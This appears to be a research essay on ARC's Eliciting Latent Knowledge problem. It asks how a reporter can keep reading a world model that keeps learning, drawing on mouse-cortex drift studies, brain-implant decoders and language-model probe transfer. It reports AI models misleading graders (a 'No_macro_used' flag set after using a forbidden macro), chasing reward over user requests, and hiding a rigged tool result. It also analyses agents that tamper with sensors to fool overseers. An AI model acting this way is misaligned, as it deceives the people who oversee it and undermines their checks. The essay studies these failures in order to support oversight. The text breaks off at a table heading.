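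Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a milder example from the same model. The instructions for a task prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions presented this variable as a way to mislead a grader. The grader plays the same role as the vault's camera. These are real incidents, whereas tampering by a brain-like AGI is still hypothetical.

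Critics could say that language-model agents now do everything ARC's planner does. They write plans, act through tools, look at the results and revise. Some evidence also points to planning inside the network. When Claude Opus 4.6 writes a rhyming couplet, its activations at the end of the first line already represent the word that will end the second. Researchers changed a rabbit to a mouse in the description of those activations, converted the edited description back into an activation and added the difference to the network. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

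In another test, a system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. Its descriptions referred to the reward and weighed both kinds of answer, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in the same way made odd answers more common. Zur, Bigelow and colleagues found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that a model is easier to steer at tokens where it is more uncertain, which suggests that its activations represent alternative continuations. The SmartVault does more than any of this at every decision, because it predicts the consequences of many plans and chooses the best.

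Still, tampering can pay without any such search. Take the earlier example, in which an honest defence produces good footage 95% of the time and looping the footage produces it 99.9% of the time. Suppose an agent that does no planning loops the footage with probability π. Its expected score is

0.999π + 0.95(1 − π) = 0.95 + 0.049π.

The score rises with π, so reinforcement learning makes looping more frequent. ARC's footnote was right to include agents of this kind. However, a planner can choose a form of tampering that has never occurred before, whereas these agents have to try looping in training, or something similar enough to generalise from, before reward can strengthen it. Tool-using language models therefore come close enough to this criterion to raise ARC's concern, but a brain-like AGI fits it better.

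Learning from human text has mixed effects. ARC's hardest cases involve a world model with no variable for "diamond". A language model has read about diamonds many times and probably has such a variable, so ontology identification should be easier. The natural language autoencoders depend on what the model learned from text, because both of their networks begin as copies of the model under study and then learn to summarise text. Some early runs without that preparation produced gibberish that still reconstructed the activations well. A brain-like AGI that had learned mostly by acting in the world might give researchers no such starting point.

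But human text also teaches a language model in detail what people believe and say, which is what a human simulator needs. So human concepts are easier to find in a language model, but it is harder to be sure that one of them represents what is true rather than what people believe. If future models learn more from acting and less from reading, they will probably become more like ARC's agent in both respects.

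Researchers can attach a reporter to either system, and they have already done so for language models. They need one because a model's output can differ from its internal state even when the model has nothing to hide. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to show that models often have their final answer while they are still writing out the reasoning that supposedly leads to it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number, which gave the user a misleading impression of where the answer came from. Descriptions of the model's internal state suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool.

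A reporter is also easier to build for a language model in one respect, because the model's weights normally stay fixed during use. Developers do retrain their models, but *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that verbalisers still work almost as well after light fine-tuning. A brain-like AGI would change its world model during use, so a reporter would have no fixed version to learn from.

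## What happens to a reporter when the world model keeps learning

A footnote in ARC's report mentions a mild form of continued learning. To predict the results of very sophisticated plans, the SmartVault's world model might need several rounds of training, each on more sophisticated plans than the last. Christiano and colleagues leave out the complications this causes and say they don't think it changes any of the dynamics they discuss.

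This is reasonable for training in rounds, because developers can pause after each round, fix θ and train a new reporter. At each pause the direct translator and the human simulator tie again, and a bad reporter that defeats a training method in one round will probably defeat it in the others. Learning during deployment has no such pause, so the reporter has to read latent states that the world model began to produce after the reporter's training ended. The tie may then break in favor of the human simulator, because some changes make the direct translator give wrong answers about clips that people can check, while the human simulator stays as accurate as before.

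Language models have mostly avoided the problem so far because developers normally keep their weights fixed during use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) judged that learning during deployment was still some way off for the most advanced models. It added that current methods for interpreting networks assume that the network doesn't change.

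### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

Older work on ontology identification began with goals rather than reporters. An agent faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and its goal may no longer make sense in the new one. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs another way to tell whether the room is at that temperature.

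One option is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the outside world, and the agent may manipulate the readings, which are only a proxy for it. Reporters face the same trade-off. A human simulator relies on the footage, so it is stable when the world model changes but easy to fool.

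De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If U gives the value of each old state, applying φ and then U gives the value of each new state. In principle, a reporter R that can only read old latent states could answer questions about a new latent state z in the same way, by computing R(question, φ(z)).

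To find φ, the method also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps are good if each model can simulate the other, a relation that computer scientists call bisimulation. For example, translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. The method chooses the maps that minimise

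Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the states. (The printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms. The dimensions of the matrices don't allow this, so the version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of a simple search maps each new end to the matching old end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It maps the new middle position to the old second or the old third with roughly equal probability. The right end keeps its value of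 1 and every other position is worth 0, which is what most people would want.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this is much less true of the middle positions than of the ends. The third of the five positions comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time. The agent's goal survives because it doesn't depend on the middle positions, but an answer to "are you in the third of the four positions?" would not survive. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and says it is not tractable for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

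Christiano and colleagues have a more basic objection. Suppose the world is in state X, but someone has tampered with the sensors so that a person would think it was in state Y. The method will map X to Y, because that reproduces the person's predictions exactly. For example, the agent in the corridor might find a booth whose screens show a perfect simulation of the corridor and respond to its steps. The old model has no state for being in a booth, and mapping the simulated right end to the real one gives the best match with the sensor readings. The agent would therefore value reaching the simulated right end as much as reaching the real one. So bisimulation leads to a human simulator when the old model is a person's. Christiano and colleagues add that this probably wouldn't surprise de Blanc, who never claimed to solve the worst case.

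### What can change

A world model that keeps learning can change in several ways, and not all of them harm a reporter. The table assumes a human simulator that looks at the footage the current world model predicts.

| Change in the world model | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New facts, same concepts | Reports the improved beliefs | As before, but may face new kinds of tampering |
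| Same concept, different encoding | Gets worse, possibly to chance or below | As before |
| One concept splits into several | Right on old cases, unpredictable on new ones | Says what a viewer would say |
| A concept disappears | Reads variables that no longer carry the answer | As before |
| A variable stays but its meaning changes | Gives plausible wrong answers | As before |
| The world model trains another model inside itself | Misses what the inner model knows | As before |

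"As before" includes being wrong about any tampering that fools people.

The easy case is when the world model learns new facts but its variables keep their meanings. Suppose the vault's world model learns that a certain lock fails in cold weather. Its probabilities for the lock and the diamond improve, and a direct translator's answers improve with them, without any retraining. The human simulator benefits only from better predictions of the footage. But the planner also uses the new facts, and may find forms of tampering that weren't available before. The human simulator could then be wrong more often, even though neither it nor the encoding has changed.

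### The same concept in a different code

A network can also change how it encodes something without any change in what it can do, which researchers call representational drift. Training on footage does little to prevent this. Take ARC's variational autoencoder, and suppose that further training rotates every latent state, so that z becomes z′ = Qz for some rotation Q. Suppose the decoder, which turns latent states into footage, changes to undo the rotation:

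p′(after | z′) = p(after | Q⁻¹z′).

The predicted footage stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler term in the loss also stays the same, because the prediction and the posterior have undergone the same reversible change. The total loss is therefore equal for every Q, provided the network can represent the rotated version. This loss does not tie the diamond to a particular direction in the latent space, so its code can move. How fast it moves in real networks has to be measured.

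The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Let d be +1 if the diamond is in the room and −1 if it is gone. The world model encodes this as

z = 2d·u + noise,

where u is a direction of length 1 in the latent space and the noise is normal with variance 1 in every direction. The direct translator measures how far z points along u and answers "yes" if the result is positive. The result is 2d plus noise, so the answer is right with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

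When the code rotates by an angle α, the direct translator still measures along u. The signal it measures shrinks to 2d·cos α while the noise stays the same, so its accuracy falls to Φ(2 cos α).

The human simulator answers "yes" if the predicted footage shows a diamond. Assume that it is also right in 97.7% of untampered cases. The decoder learns along with the rest of the world model, so the rotation doesn't change the footage or the human simulator's accuracy. In tampered cases, the diamond is gone but the footage shows it as clearly as in untampered cases, so the human simulator is right only 2.3% of the time.

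| Rotation | Direct translator, all cases | Human simulator, untampered cases | Human simulator, tampered cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 30° | 95.8% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 90° | 50.0% | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The direct translator does worse than guessing once the rotation passes 90°, and at 120° it is right only 15.9% of the time. The world model has lost no information, since a new readout along the rotated direction would be right 97.7% of the time at any angle.

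Overseers can normally score reporters only on cases where they know what happened. After a 60° rotation, the direct translator would score 84.1% on those cases and the human simulator 97.7%, so overseers would probably keep the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Including tampered cases in the score wouldn't necessarily help. The human simulator misses nearly all of them and the direct translator still catches most, but the human simulator has the higher overall accuracy until about 14% of all cases involve tampering.

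Training on several versions of the world model creates the same bias. Suppose half the training clips come from before a 90° rotation and half from after it, and the reporter can't tell which is which. The best possible readout of the latent state lies halfway between the old and new directions and is right 92.1% of the time. A human simulator still gets 97.7% on untampered clips, so training would favour it. An agent that learns during use needs a reporter that works with at least every version of the world model it will pass through, which conflicts with ARC's proposed penalty on reporters that work with many different world models.

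The human simulator's advantage depends on its access to the current decoder. In ARC's variational autoencoder, the reporter receives only the question and z, so a human simulator might contain its own copy of the decoder, which would misread the footage after a rotation. It might instead reuse what the world model has learned about people, perhaps by reading a variable for what viewers believe. The way the world model encodes that variable can drift too. Christiano and colleagues think some reuse is almost inevitable if the reporter and the world model train together, but they focus on reporters that model people independently because those are the more general counterexample. If the human simulator had no access to the current footage, drift would harm both kinds of reporter and would at least give people no new reason to prefer the human simulator.

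### When a concept splits

Alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term model splintering for what happens when concepts that worked in one imperfect model become ambiguous in a better one. In his formal version, a model consists of a set of features, the range of environments in which it is valid, and a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. A refined model covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. A goal from the old model can usually be extended to the refined one in many ways that agree on everything the old model covered. The goal splinters if it has no natural extension, or if it has more than one and they disagree about the new cases.

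Suppose that every diamond in the vault's training clips was natural, and the world model later learns to represent natural and laboratory-grown diamonds separately. "Diamond" could now mean only the natural kind or both kinds, and both definitions give the same label to every old clip. A new distinction doesn't always create this ambiguity. If the world model learned to distinguish faint shades of yellow in stones that everyone calls diamonds, any sensible extension of the old concept would cover all the shades.

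If someone swaps the owner's stone for a laboratory-grown one, the direct translator's answer to "is there a diamond in the room?" depends on what happened to the variables it reads. If those variables now respond only to natural stones, the translator will say no. The human simulator will say yes, because a viewer sees a diamond. Either answer is defensible. But "nobody has touched the owner's diamond" is plainly false, and a reporter should still say so after the split.

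Narrow elicitation avoids most of the ambiguity because it covers only plain questions. Christiano and colleagues call work on model splintering the "other half" of ontology identification, and they describe it as starting from a partial translation that already handles plain questions. In their example, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. It is unclear whether the object counts as a strawberry, but the question of whether someone picked it from a plant has a clear answer. If the plant is suspicious, one can ask where it came from, and continue back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

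This works as long as the reporter can still answer the plain questions. ARC is trying to get a reporter to do that for a fixed world model. If the world model keeps learning, a partial translation that worked last month may no longer work.

### When a concept disappears or changes its meaning

ARC's counterexample to imitative generalization was that the best predictive model may have no variable for "diamond". Christiano and colleagues add in a footnote that the model might formally keep such variables but change their meaning, which would be just as bad, or worse if people didn't notice.

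The variables a reporter reads can also fall out of use, or change meaning while still in use. If the variable for the diamond falls out of use, the reporter's answers will probably become erratic, and people checking ordinary clips may notice. A change in meaning is more dangerous. Suppose the variable gradually comes to track whether a diamond is visible on camera. The reporter's answers remain correct wherever the camera shows the truth, so tests on ordinary clips reveal no problem. But a reporter that began as a direct translator now gives much the same answers as a human simulator, even though its own weights haven't changed.

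A world model can stop representing a variable and still contain the knowledge needed to infer it. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology without representing what any individual believes or wants. Someone could still work out facts about individuals from those principles, but the reporter would have to do more work to infer them, and training might produce a human simulator instead of a reporter that does so.

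Another example from Christiano and colleagues shows how a reporter should translate a mistaken concept. People believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, but the AI represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and people can explain this only by miasma, the reporter should answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern they use the word for. But if a terrorist poisoned the guests one by one, it should answer that miasma was not the cause. They wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a clear failure, since the concept is too vague. Still, the example suggests that a reporter can answer questions about a concept missing from the world model if the world model tracks whatever the concept was tracking.

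If the world model no longer tracks a fact, there may be nothing left to elicit. This came up in the discussion under the announcement of ARC's report, where a reader proposed comparing states in a person's model with states in the machine's by how differently the two models predict future observations, an approach close to de Blanc's. ARC replied by describing a box that intercepts the camera and the actuators and simulates the person's model. By that measure, the tampered state would be at zero distance from the state it imitates.

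The reader answered that a world model that predicts the same future for both states behaves like one that believes they are the same, so it has no latent knowledge of the difference. An earlier version might have distinguished them, in which case people would have to question the model at training checkpoints. ARC countered that the model does know about the tampering, because it had to reason about how the sensors would fail to predict that its actions would lead to it. When the reader suggested that some models might be mistaken about where those actions lead, ARC replied that planning with such a model wouldn't get the details of the tampering right.

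ARC's reply is convincing for the moment when the agent chooses its plan, but less so for a world model that keeps learning for months after the tampering. If the distinction no longer helps to predict anything, further learning may overwrite it. The knowledge would then be available only for a limited time, and people who consulted the reporter occasionally could miss it.

### A model learned inside the world model

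Christiano and colleagues discuss another kind of change, which they call learned learning. Once a world model has identified the kinds of objects in a scene, it might train a special-purpose model to simulate them faster. This inner model has its own latent knowledge, which may be encoded differently from one input to the next.

Suppose an unfamiliar robot enters the vault, and the world model trains a small model of how the robot moves. Only the small model represents whether the robot is carrying the diamond. A reporter that translates the rest of the latent state perfectly still couldn't report whether the robot has it. Freezing θ doesn't prevent this, because the world model can train the small model within a single prediction.

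To answer honestly, the outer reporter would have to train an inner reporter for the small model, using a method that favours direct translation, and then use the inner reporter's answers. Christiano and colleagues don't think that solving a small version of ELK for every input would necessarily be too slow. The world model is already solving a learning problem for each input, and a solution to ELK that needs little compute would add little to that computation. If the method requires human labels, the outer reporter would need to replace them with what it has learned about people.

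ARC's researchers worry that training would instead produce what they call a meta-human-simulator. This is an outer reporter that uses plain gradient descent to train an inner reporter to answer as a human would, and then repeats the inner reporter's answers. It does as well as the honest version on clips that people can judge. The researchers look for a better method than plain gradient descent because they care about the clips that people can't judge. The outer reporter's training loss doesn't cover those clips, so it doesn't reward the outer reporter for finding a better method.

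Christiano and colleagues have only preliminary ideas for dealing with this. People might learn to identify the inner learner and apply a solution to ELK to it themselves, or the outer reporter might have to provide evidence that its answer came from a sound method. Some solutions might also carry over unchanged from the outer training to the inner training. They doubt that the penalty on downstream variables would, because finding the inner reporter takes far more computation than running it once to get an answer.

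They postpone the problem until they know how to handle a world model without inner learning, because they can't yet say what the inner training should do. They are very unsure how much of the difficulty they have postponed. Learned learning is one of several cases in which the trained model itself runs an optimisation, and they estimate that the simpler problem of matching two ontologies could be 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5%.

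## Measurements of readouts from networks that change

The rotation in the diamond example was invented. To measure how fast real codes change, researchers have to train a readout, keep it fixed while the network changes, and then test it again. Neuroscientists have done this in mice over several weeks. Engineers who build brain implants face the same situation whenever a user returns the next day, and interpretability researchers have more recently tried it on language models.

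Experimenters in these studies can nearly always check the right answer, such as which way the mouse turned, and the answer means the same thing throughout. The results are therefore good evidence about representational drift but much weaker evidence about concepts that split or disappear. Nobody tampers with what an observer sees, so a direct translator and a human simulator would usually get the same score.

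### A month in the mouse cortex

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The colour of the walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. Once the mice had learned this, the researchers imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex almost every day for about a month. The mice needed this region for the task, since silencing it with light in a separate group reduced performance from about 85% correct to just above chance.

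The neurons' roles changed while behaviour stayed mostly stable. On any one day, about 29% of the active neurons carried information about the cue and the turn. Of the neurons tracked on 15 or more days, only about 2% carried it on all of those days.

A linear decoder trained on one day got worse as the gap to the test day grew. It stayed above chance because neurons seldom reversed their preference, which would have pushed the decoder towards the wrong answer. Only 4.7% switched to significantly preferring the opposite kind of trial, whereas randomly reshuffling the neurons would have produced 45% to 50%. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference, and a loss only weakens the decoder's signal. In the diamond example, these changes correspond to a rotation of less than 90°.

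Two of the mice later learned two new cues. Day-to-day drift did not speed up, but neurons that had recently responded to the old cues were disproportionately likely to respond to the new ones. Learning the new cues therefore reused neurons that a decoder might already have been reading.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used the same recordings to decode the mouse's position, speed and heading, which is harder than telling left from right. A decoder trained and tested on the same day misjudged position by 47 cm on average, compared with about 150 cm for chance. Decoders tested on other days did worse. A single decoder fitted to several days together was somewhat less accurate than a new decoder for each day, but the loss was smaller than random drift would have caused.

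Changing the decoder's weights by roughly 12% to 25% per session was enough to match the fresh decoders. Rule and colleagues calculated this using the mouse's true movements in every session, so the figure shows how much correction a readout needs but not whether the correction could be found without that data.

Readouts lose more accuracy over time in the olfactory cortex. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days and tested their responses to four or eight odours every eight days. The responses on one day explained 52% of the variance in the responses eight days later, and 8% after 32 days. The accuracy of a classifier that used the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff fell from 74% to 33%, where chance is 25%. Training on several earlier days together did not help, but a classifier trained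 and tested on the same day worked nearly as well at the end of the month as at the beginning.

An odour's meaning to the mouse had no detectable effect on how fast its code drifted. Mice that had received a shock with one odour kept fleeing from it throughout the experiment, yet its code drifted about as fast as the codes for neutral odours. Daily exposure slowed the drift to 0.4° a day, compared with 0.9° for an unfamiliar odour, but this advantage disappeared once the exposure stopped. If artificial networks behave similarly, the concepts an agent uses every day would be the safest for a reporter to read, and those for rare events, presumably including sensor tampering, would be the least safe.

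Without daily exposure, the drift was about 1° a day. A total turn of 30° would lower the diamond readout's performance by only two percentage points, far less than the odour classifier's drop. The two aren't directly comparable, because the daily figure leaves out the scatter between trials on the same day and the classifier depends on differences between odours rather than the overall response to each one.

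Schoonover and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities among the odours' codes also changed gradually. Rotating the whole code would have preserved that pattern, so no single rotation could have repaired the classifier. However, they had deliberately chosen very different odours, and the codes for more closely related ones might have kept more of their structure.

Drift is widespread but not universal. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked more than 110,000 neurons over 47 days and found drift in all four cortical regions they studied. By contrast, neurons in the olfactory bulb, which sends odour signals to the olfactory cortex, gave relatively stable responses over months in *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*.

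### Readouts that correct themselves

The mice kept turning the right way and fleeing the right odour, so their brains must either read something stable or keep adjusting. In *Self-healing codes*, Rule and O'Leary (2022) propose a way for downstream neurons to adjust without an outside signal about whether they are right.

In the simulation, 100 neurons encode a position on a circular track, and the position each neuron prefers changes over time. A readout neuron learns to fire at one position, and two rules then adjust it. Homeostasis keeps the average and variability of its firing near their original levels. Hebbian learning strengthens connections from inputs that are active when the readout neuron fires, but only when its firing has strayed from those levels.

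This works because only a few inputs change at a time. The others still make the readout neuron fire at the right position, and its firing serves as the training label for the inputs that have changed. With fixed weights, the response faded. With homeostasis alone, the neuron eventually switched to firing at a random new position. With both rules, it kept firing at its original position while all 100 inputs were replaced twice.

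Even so, the readout eventually degrades, because Hebbian learning favours the few positions where the inputs vary most. It lasted much longer when Rule and O'Leary added fixed connections that stored how a group of readout neurons normally fire together. This works only if those connections don't drift and the network uses them often enough to correct errors while they are small. The simulated neurons never stop encoding position, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when a network stops representing a concept.

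Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, asked how well any method of this sort could do. Their simulated neurons each prefer one direction, such as the direction an animal's head is pointing. The decoder learns the true directions on the first day and never again. From then on it uses the fact that neurons with similar preferences tend to fire together. If X_t is the activity on day t and θᵢ is the preference of neuron i, the decoder's new estimates are

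θ̂_t = argmax_θ [ log g(X_t, θ) + Σᵢ log f(θᵢ, θ̂ᵢ,ₜ₋₁) ].

The function g measures how well a set of preferences explains which neurons fire together, and f measures how likely each preference is given yesterday's estimate.

The second term is essential. If every preference turned by 10° overnight, the same neurons would still fire together, so the decoder would keep yesterday's estimates and be wrong by 10° from then on. Rule and O'Leary saw such a turn happen slowly on their circular track, and found that a T-shaped maze, which lacks the circle's rotational symmetry, prevented it.

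The adaptive decoder stayed accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance accuracy, but each day's estimate builds on the last, so errors can accumulate. It stayed accurate longer with larger populations of neurons. Sudden drift, in which a few neurons change completely, was easier to track than gradual drift, in which all of them change slightly, because large jumps are easier to distinguish from noise. In real recordings, Micou and O'Leary attributed about 74% of the change in mouse parietal cortex and 58% of the change in visual cortex to sudden jumps, though they call these comparisons preliminary.

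A more basic difficulty is that a readout based only on neural activity can't reliably distinguish unusual patterns caused by a change in the neural code from those caused by a change in the world. In the SmartVault, a new kind of tampering might produce an unusual pattern. A self-correcting reporter could treat it as drift and adjust until the pattern looked normal.

### Brain implants and their decoders

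A brain-computer interface records brain activity through implanted electrodes and uses a decoder to turn it into movements of a cursor or a limb. People with paralysis can control devices this way, but *From monkeys to humans* notes that any fixed decoder tends to perform worse over time. The usual remedy is recalibration, which interrupts normal use while the user attempts a set of known movements to give the engineers new labels.

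Much of the decline may be unrelated to the brain's code. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* lists possible causes, including tiny movements of the electrodes, changes in the surrounding tissue, and neurons that switch between active and inactive states. The set of recorded signals can change within days or even hours. Karpowicz (2022), in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through nonlinear manifold alignment with dynamics*, adds malfunctioning electrodes to the list. If an electrode slips from one neuron to its neighbour, the decoder receives the wrong input even though neither neuron has changed.

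The drift studies guarded against this. Driscoll and colleagues identified the same neurons in images from each day and checked them by eye. Schoonover and colleagues estimated that their neurons had moved by a median of only 3.5 micrometres relative to the electrodes, less than half the typical distance to the most similar other neuron. More convincingly, the same neurons' responses in the same sessions drifted quickly for unfamiliar odours and slowly for familiar ones, whereas a slipping electrode would have affected both.

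Changes in behaviour are harder to exclude as a cause of drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of the measured drift to changes in how animals sample a stimulus. Driscoll and colleagues accounted for running speed and position in the maze and still found that the neurons' relationships to behaviour changed.

Overseers of an artificial network can read the same variables every time, so the failure rate of implants is a poor guide to how soon a reporter would fail. The methods for repairing a decoder are more relevant because they must work when the relationship between the recorded channels and the user's intentions changes for any reason.

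Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, exploit the fact that the activity on many electrodes mostly varies in a few shared ways. Their method, in outline, goes like this:

1. On the calibration day, describe the recordings as x = Λ₀f + noise. Here x is the activity on all the electrodes after subtracting its average, f is a short list of factors, and the matrix Λ₀ gives the effect of each factor on each electrode.
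2. Train a decoder to read the intended movement from f, using labels.
3. On a later day, fit a new matrix Λₖ to new recordings, without labels.
4. Find the rotation O that brings the new matrix closest to the old one, by minimising ‖Λ₀ − ΛₖO‖².
5. Apply that rotation to the new factors, and give the result, Oᵀf, to the old decoder.

The fourth step works only if some electrodes still record roughly what they did before. If the recordings from all of them had changed at random, even the best rotation would be meaningless.

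Degenhart and colleagues tested the method on monkeys controlling a cursor while the recordings changed severely and abruptly. The monkeys recovered proficient control across multiple days. The method can outperform recalibration with labels, and it worked when the activity contained little information about the cursor's direction. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (2025) uses more of the available structure by aligning how activity unfolds over time.

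The longest recordings span 1,106 and 871 days, from two people who imagined reaching towards targets. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, aligned the recordings from every pair of days and found a stable underlying structure throughout. This is compatible with the drift in mouse parietal cortex, because a structure shared by many neurons can persist while individual neurons change roles.

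But the experimenters helped the alignment by having participants imagine the same movements each time, which supplies some of the information that labels would. Bashford and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of signals that rise and fall together in two recordings. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out that such a comparison needs trials with matching starts, ends and lengths, which everyday movements rarely provide.

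### Probes on language models after more training

Artificial networks make the test much cleaner. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models, which are language models before any assistant training. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of the same model and to a distilled version, which had learned to reason from 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

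The 450 prompts in the main test include harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Between a base model and its successor, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17° to 35°. If rotation were the only problem, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation available to a new probe, which is the same rule as in the diamond example. For the distilled models, the results were:

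| Base model | Rotation | Share predicted by cos θ | Share kept | AUROC on base model | AUROC on distilled model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 82% | 98% | 0.878 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 82% | 88% | 0.908 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 86% | 92% | 0.899 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 86% | 95% | 0.931 | 0.942 |

The probes did better than the rule predicts, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their output. The size of the rotation did not clearly predict which probes would lose accuracy, so measuring angles cannot replace testing the readout.

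AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an alarm needs one, and thresholds transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of those that sounded harmful but were not. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models, they wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of such prompts, although their AUROC had barely changed. A reporter that blocks plans could likewise start blocking many more good ones without getting any worse at telling good plans from bad.

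Results for sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a dictionary of features, are more mixed. Tsatsos recounts that in 2024 Kissane and colleagues applied dictionaries from base models to the matching chat models. For Mistral-7B, the base dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a new one. For Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the activations poorly. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse in three other model families. The old features stayed relevant but activated in different patterns. The verbalisers discussed earlier, which describe activations in words, also kept working after light fine-tuning.

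Reinforcement learning would be closer to the case of an agent that learns as it acts. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that the available checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning had barely changed from their base models, with cosines between activations of at least 0.9998. That change is too small to test a probe. It is also weak reassurance about a brain-like AGI, which would still be building its world model, whereas these language models had learned most of what they knew before the reinforcement learning began. All of these studies also compare a few finished versions of a model rather than following a readout while learning continues.

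### When the answers change and the knowledge doesn't

Further training can change a model's answers more than its representations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained to act as assistants. One task was to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, both before and after post-training. Several base models nevertheless judged the negated statements poorly, and post-training fixed these errors.

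On another task, deciding whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average, although probes could separate the two kinds of text well. Where Laubrock traced these changes through the network, they were mainly in the activations after the text, from the middle layers onwards, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. A probe on the text itself is therefore probably safer than one on the activations where the answer forms. This also gives some support to ARC's decision to separate the reporter from the answers the system has learned to give.

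Readouts can even work on a different network if there is a way to translate between the two. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those about code and language. Retraining them on the same features fixed this, so the features already contained the information.

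*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) attempts such moves using only unlabelled text, much as the implant researchers do. Better alignment between two models did not mean that probes transferred better. Two models can match closely overall but poorly in the one direction a probe reads. This is a reason for caution about aligning a reporter to a drifting world model without checking the reporter's answers.

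In the experiments by Tsatsos, changing the prompts lowered the probes' AUROC far more than changing the model did. On the base models, AUROC fell by 0.09 to 0.24 between the first set of prompts and the second, while the largest loss from moving a probe to a successor was 0.015. The probes had partly learned to recognise requests that *sound* harmful, and they still did this on the successors.

Laubrock found something similar when he fine-tuned a model on 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages, matching a probe of the base model that had also been trained on news. A readout can keep working after the network changes and still be wrong about unfamiliar cases. An agent that learns during deployment would face both problems together, because it learns from new situations.

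## Which training methods survive a changing world model

To get truthful answers from an agent that learns as it acts, overseers have to keep its reporter current. They can stop the world model from learning, leave the reporter alone, retrain the reporter at intervals, train it together with the world model, or convert each new latent state into the old encoding. With any of these options, they also need something that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues analysed their penalties for a fixed world model, so the claims below about a changing one are inferred from how the penalties work.

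An agent with a changing world model can be quite simple. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes one that repeats the same loop at every time step:

1. It recalculates the world model's weights from running totals of what it has observed.
2. A planner uses the new weights to choose an action.
3. The agent takes the action and observes the result.
4. It adds the result to the totals.

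The agent uses new weights to choose each action, so overseers would have to interrupt the loop to train a reporter on them. Only the encoder, which turns states and actions into features, stays fixed. It would be harder to use a reporter on an agent that also learned its features.

### Five ways to keep a reporter current

| Method | Cost in capability | Cost in labels | Delay | Changes it handles |
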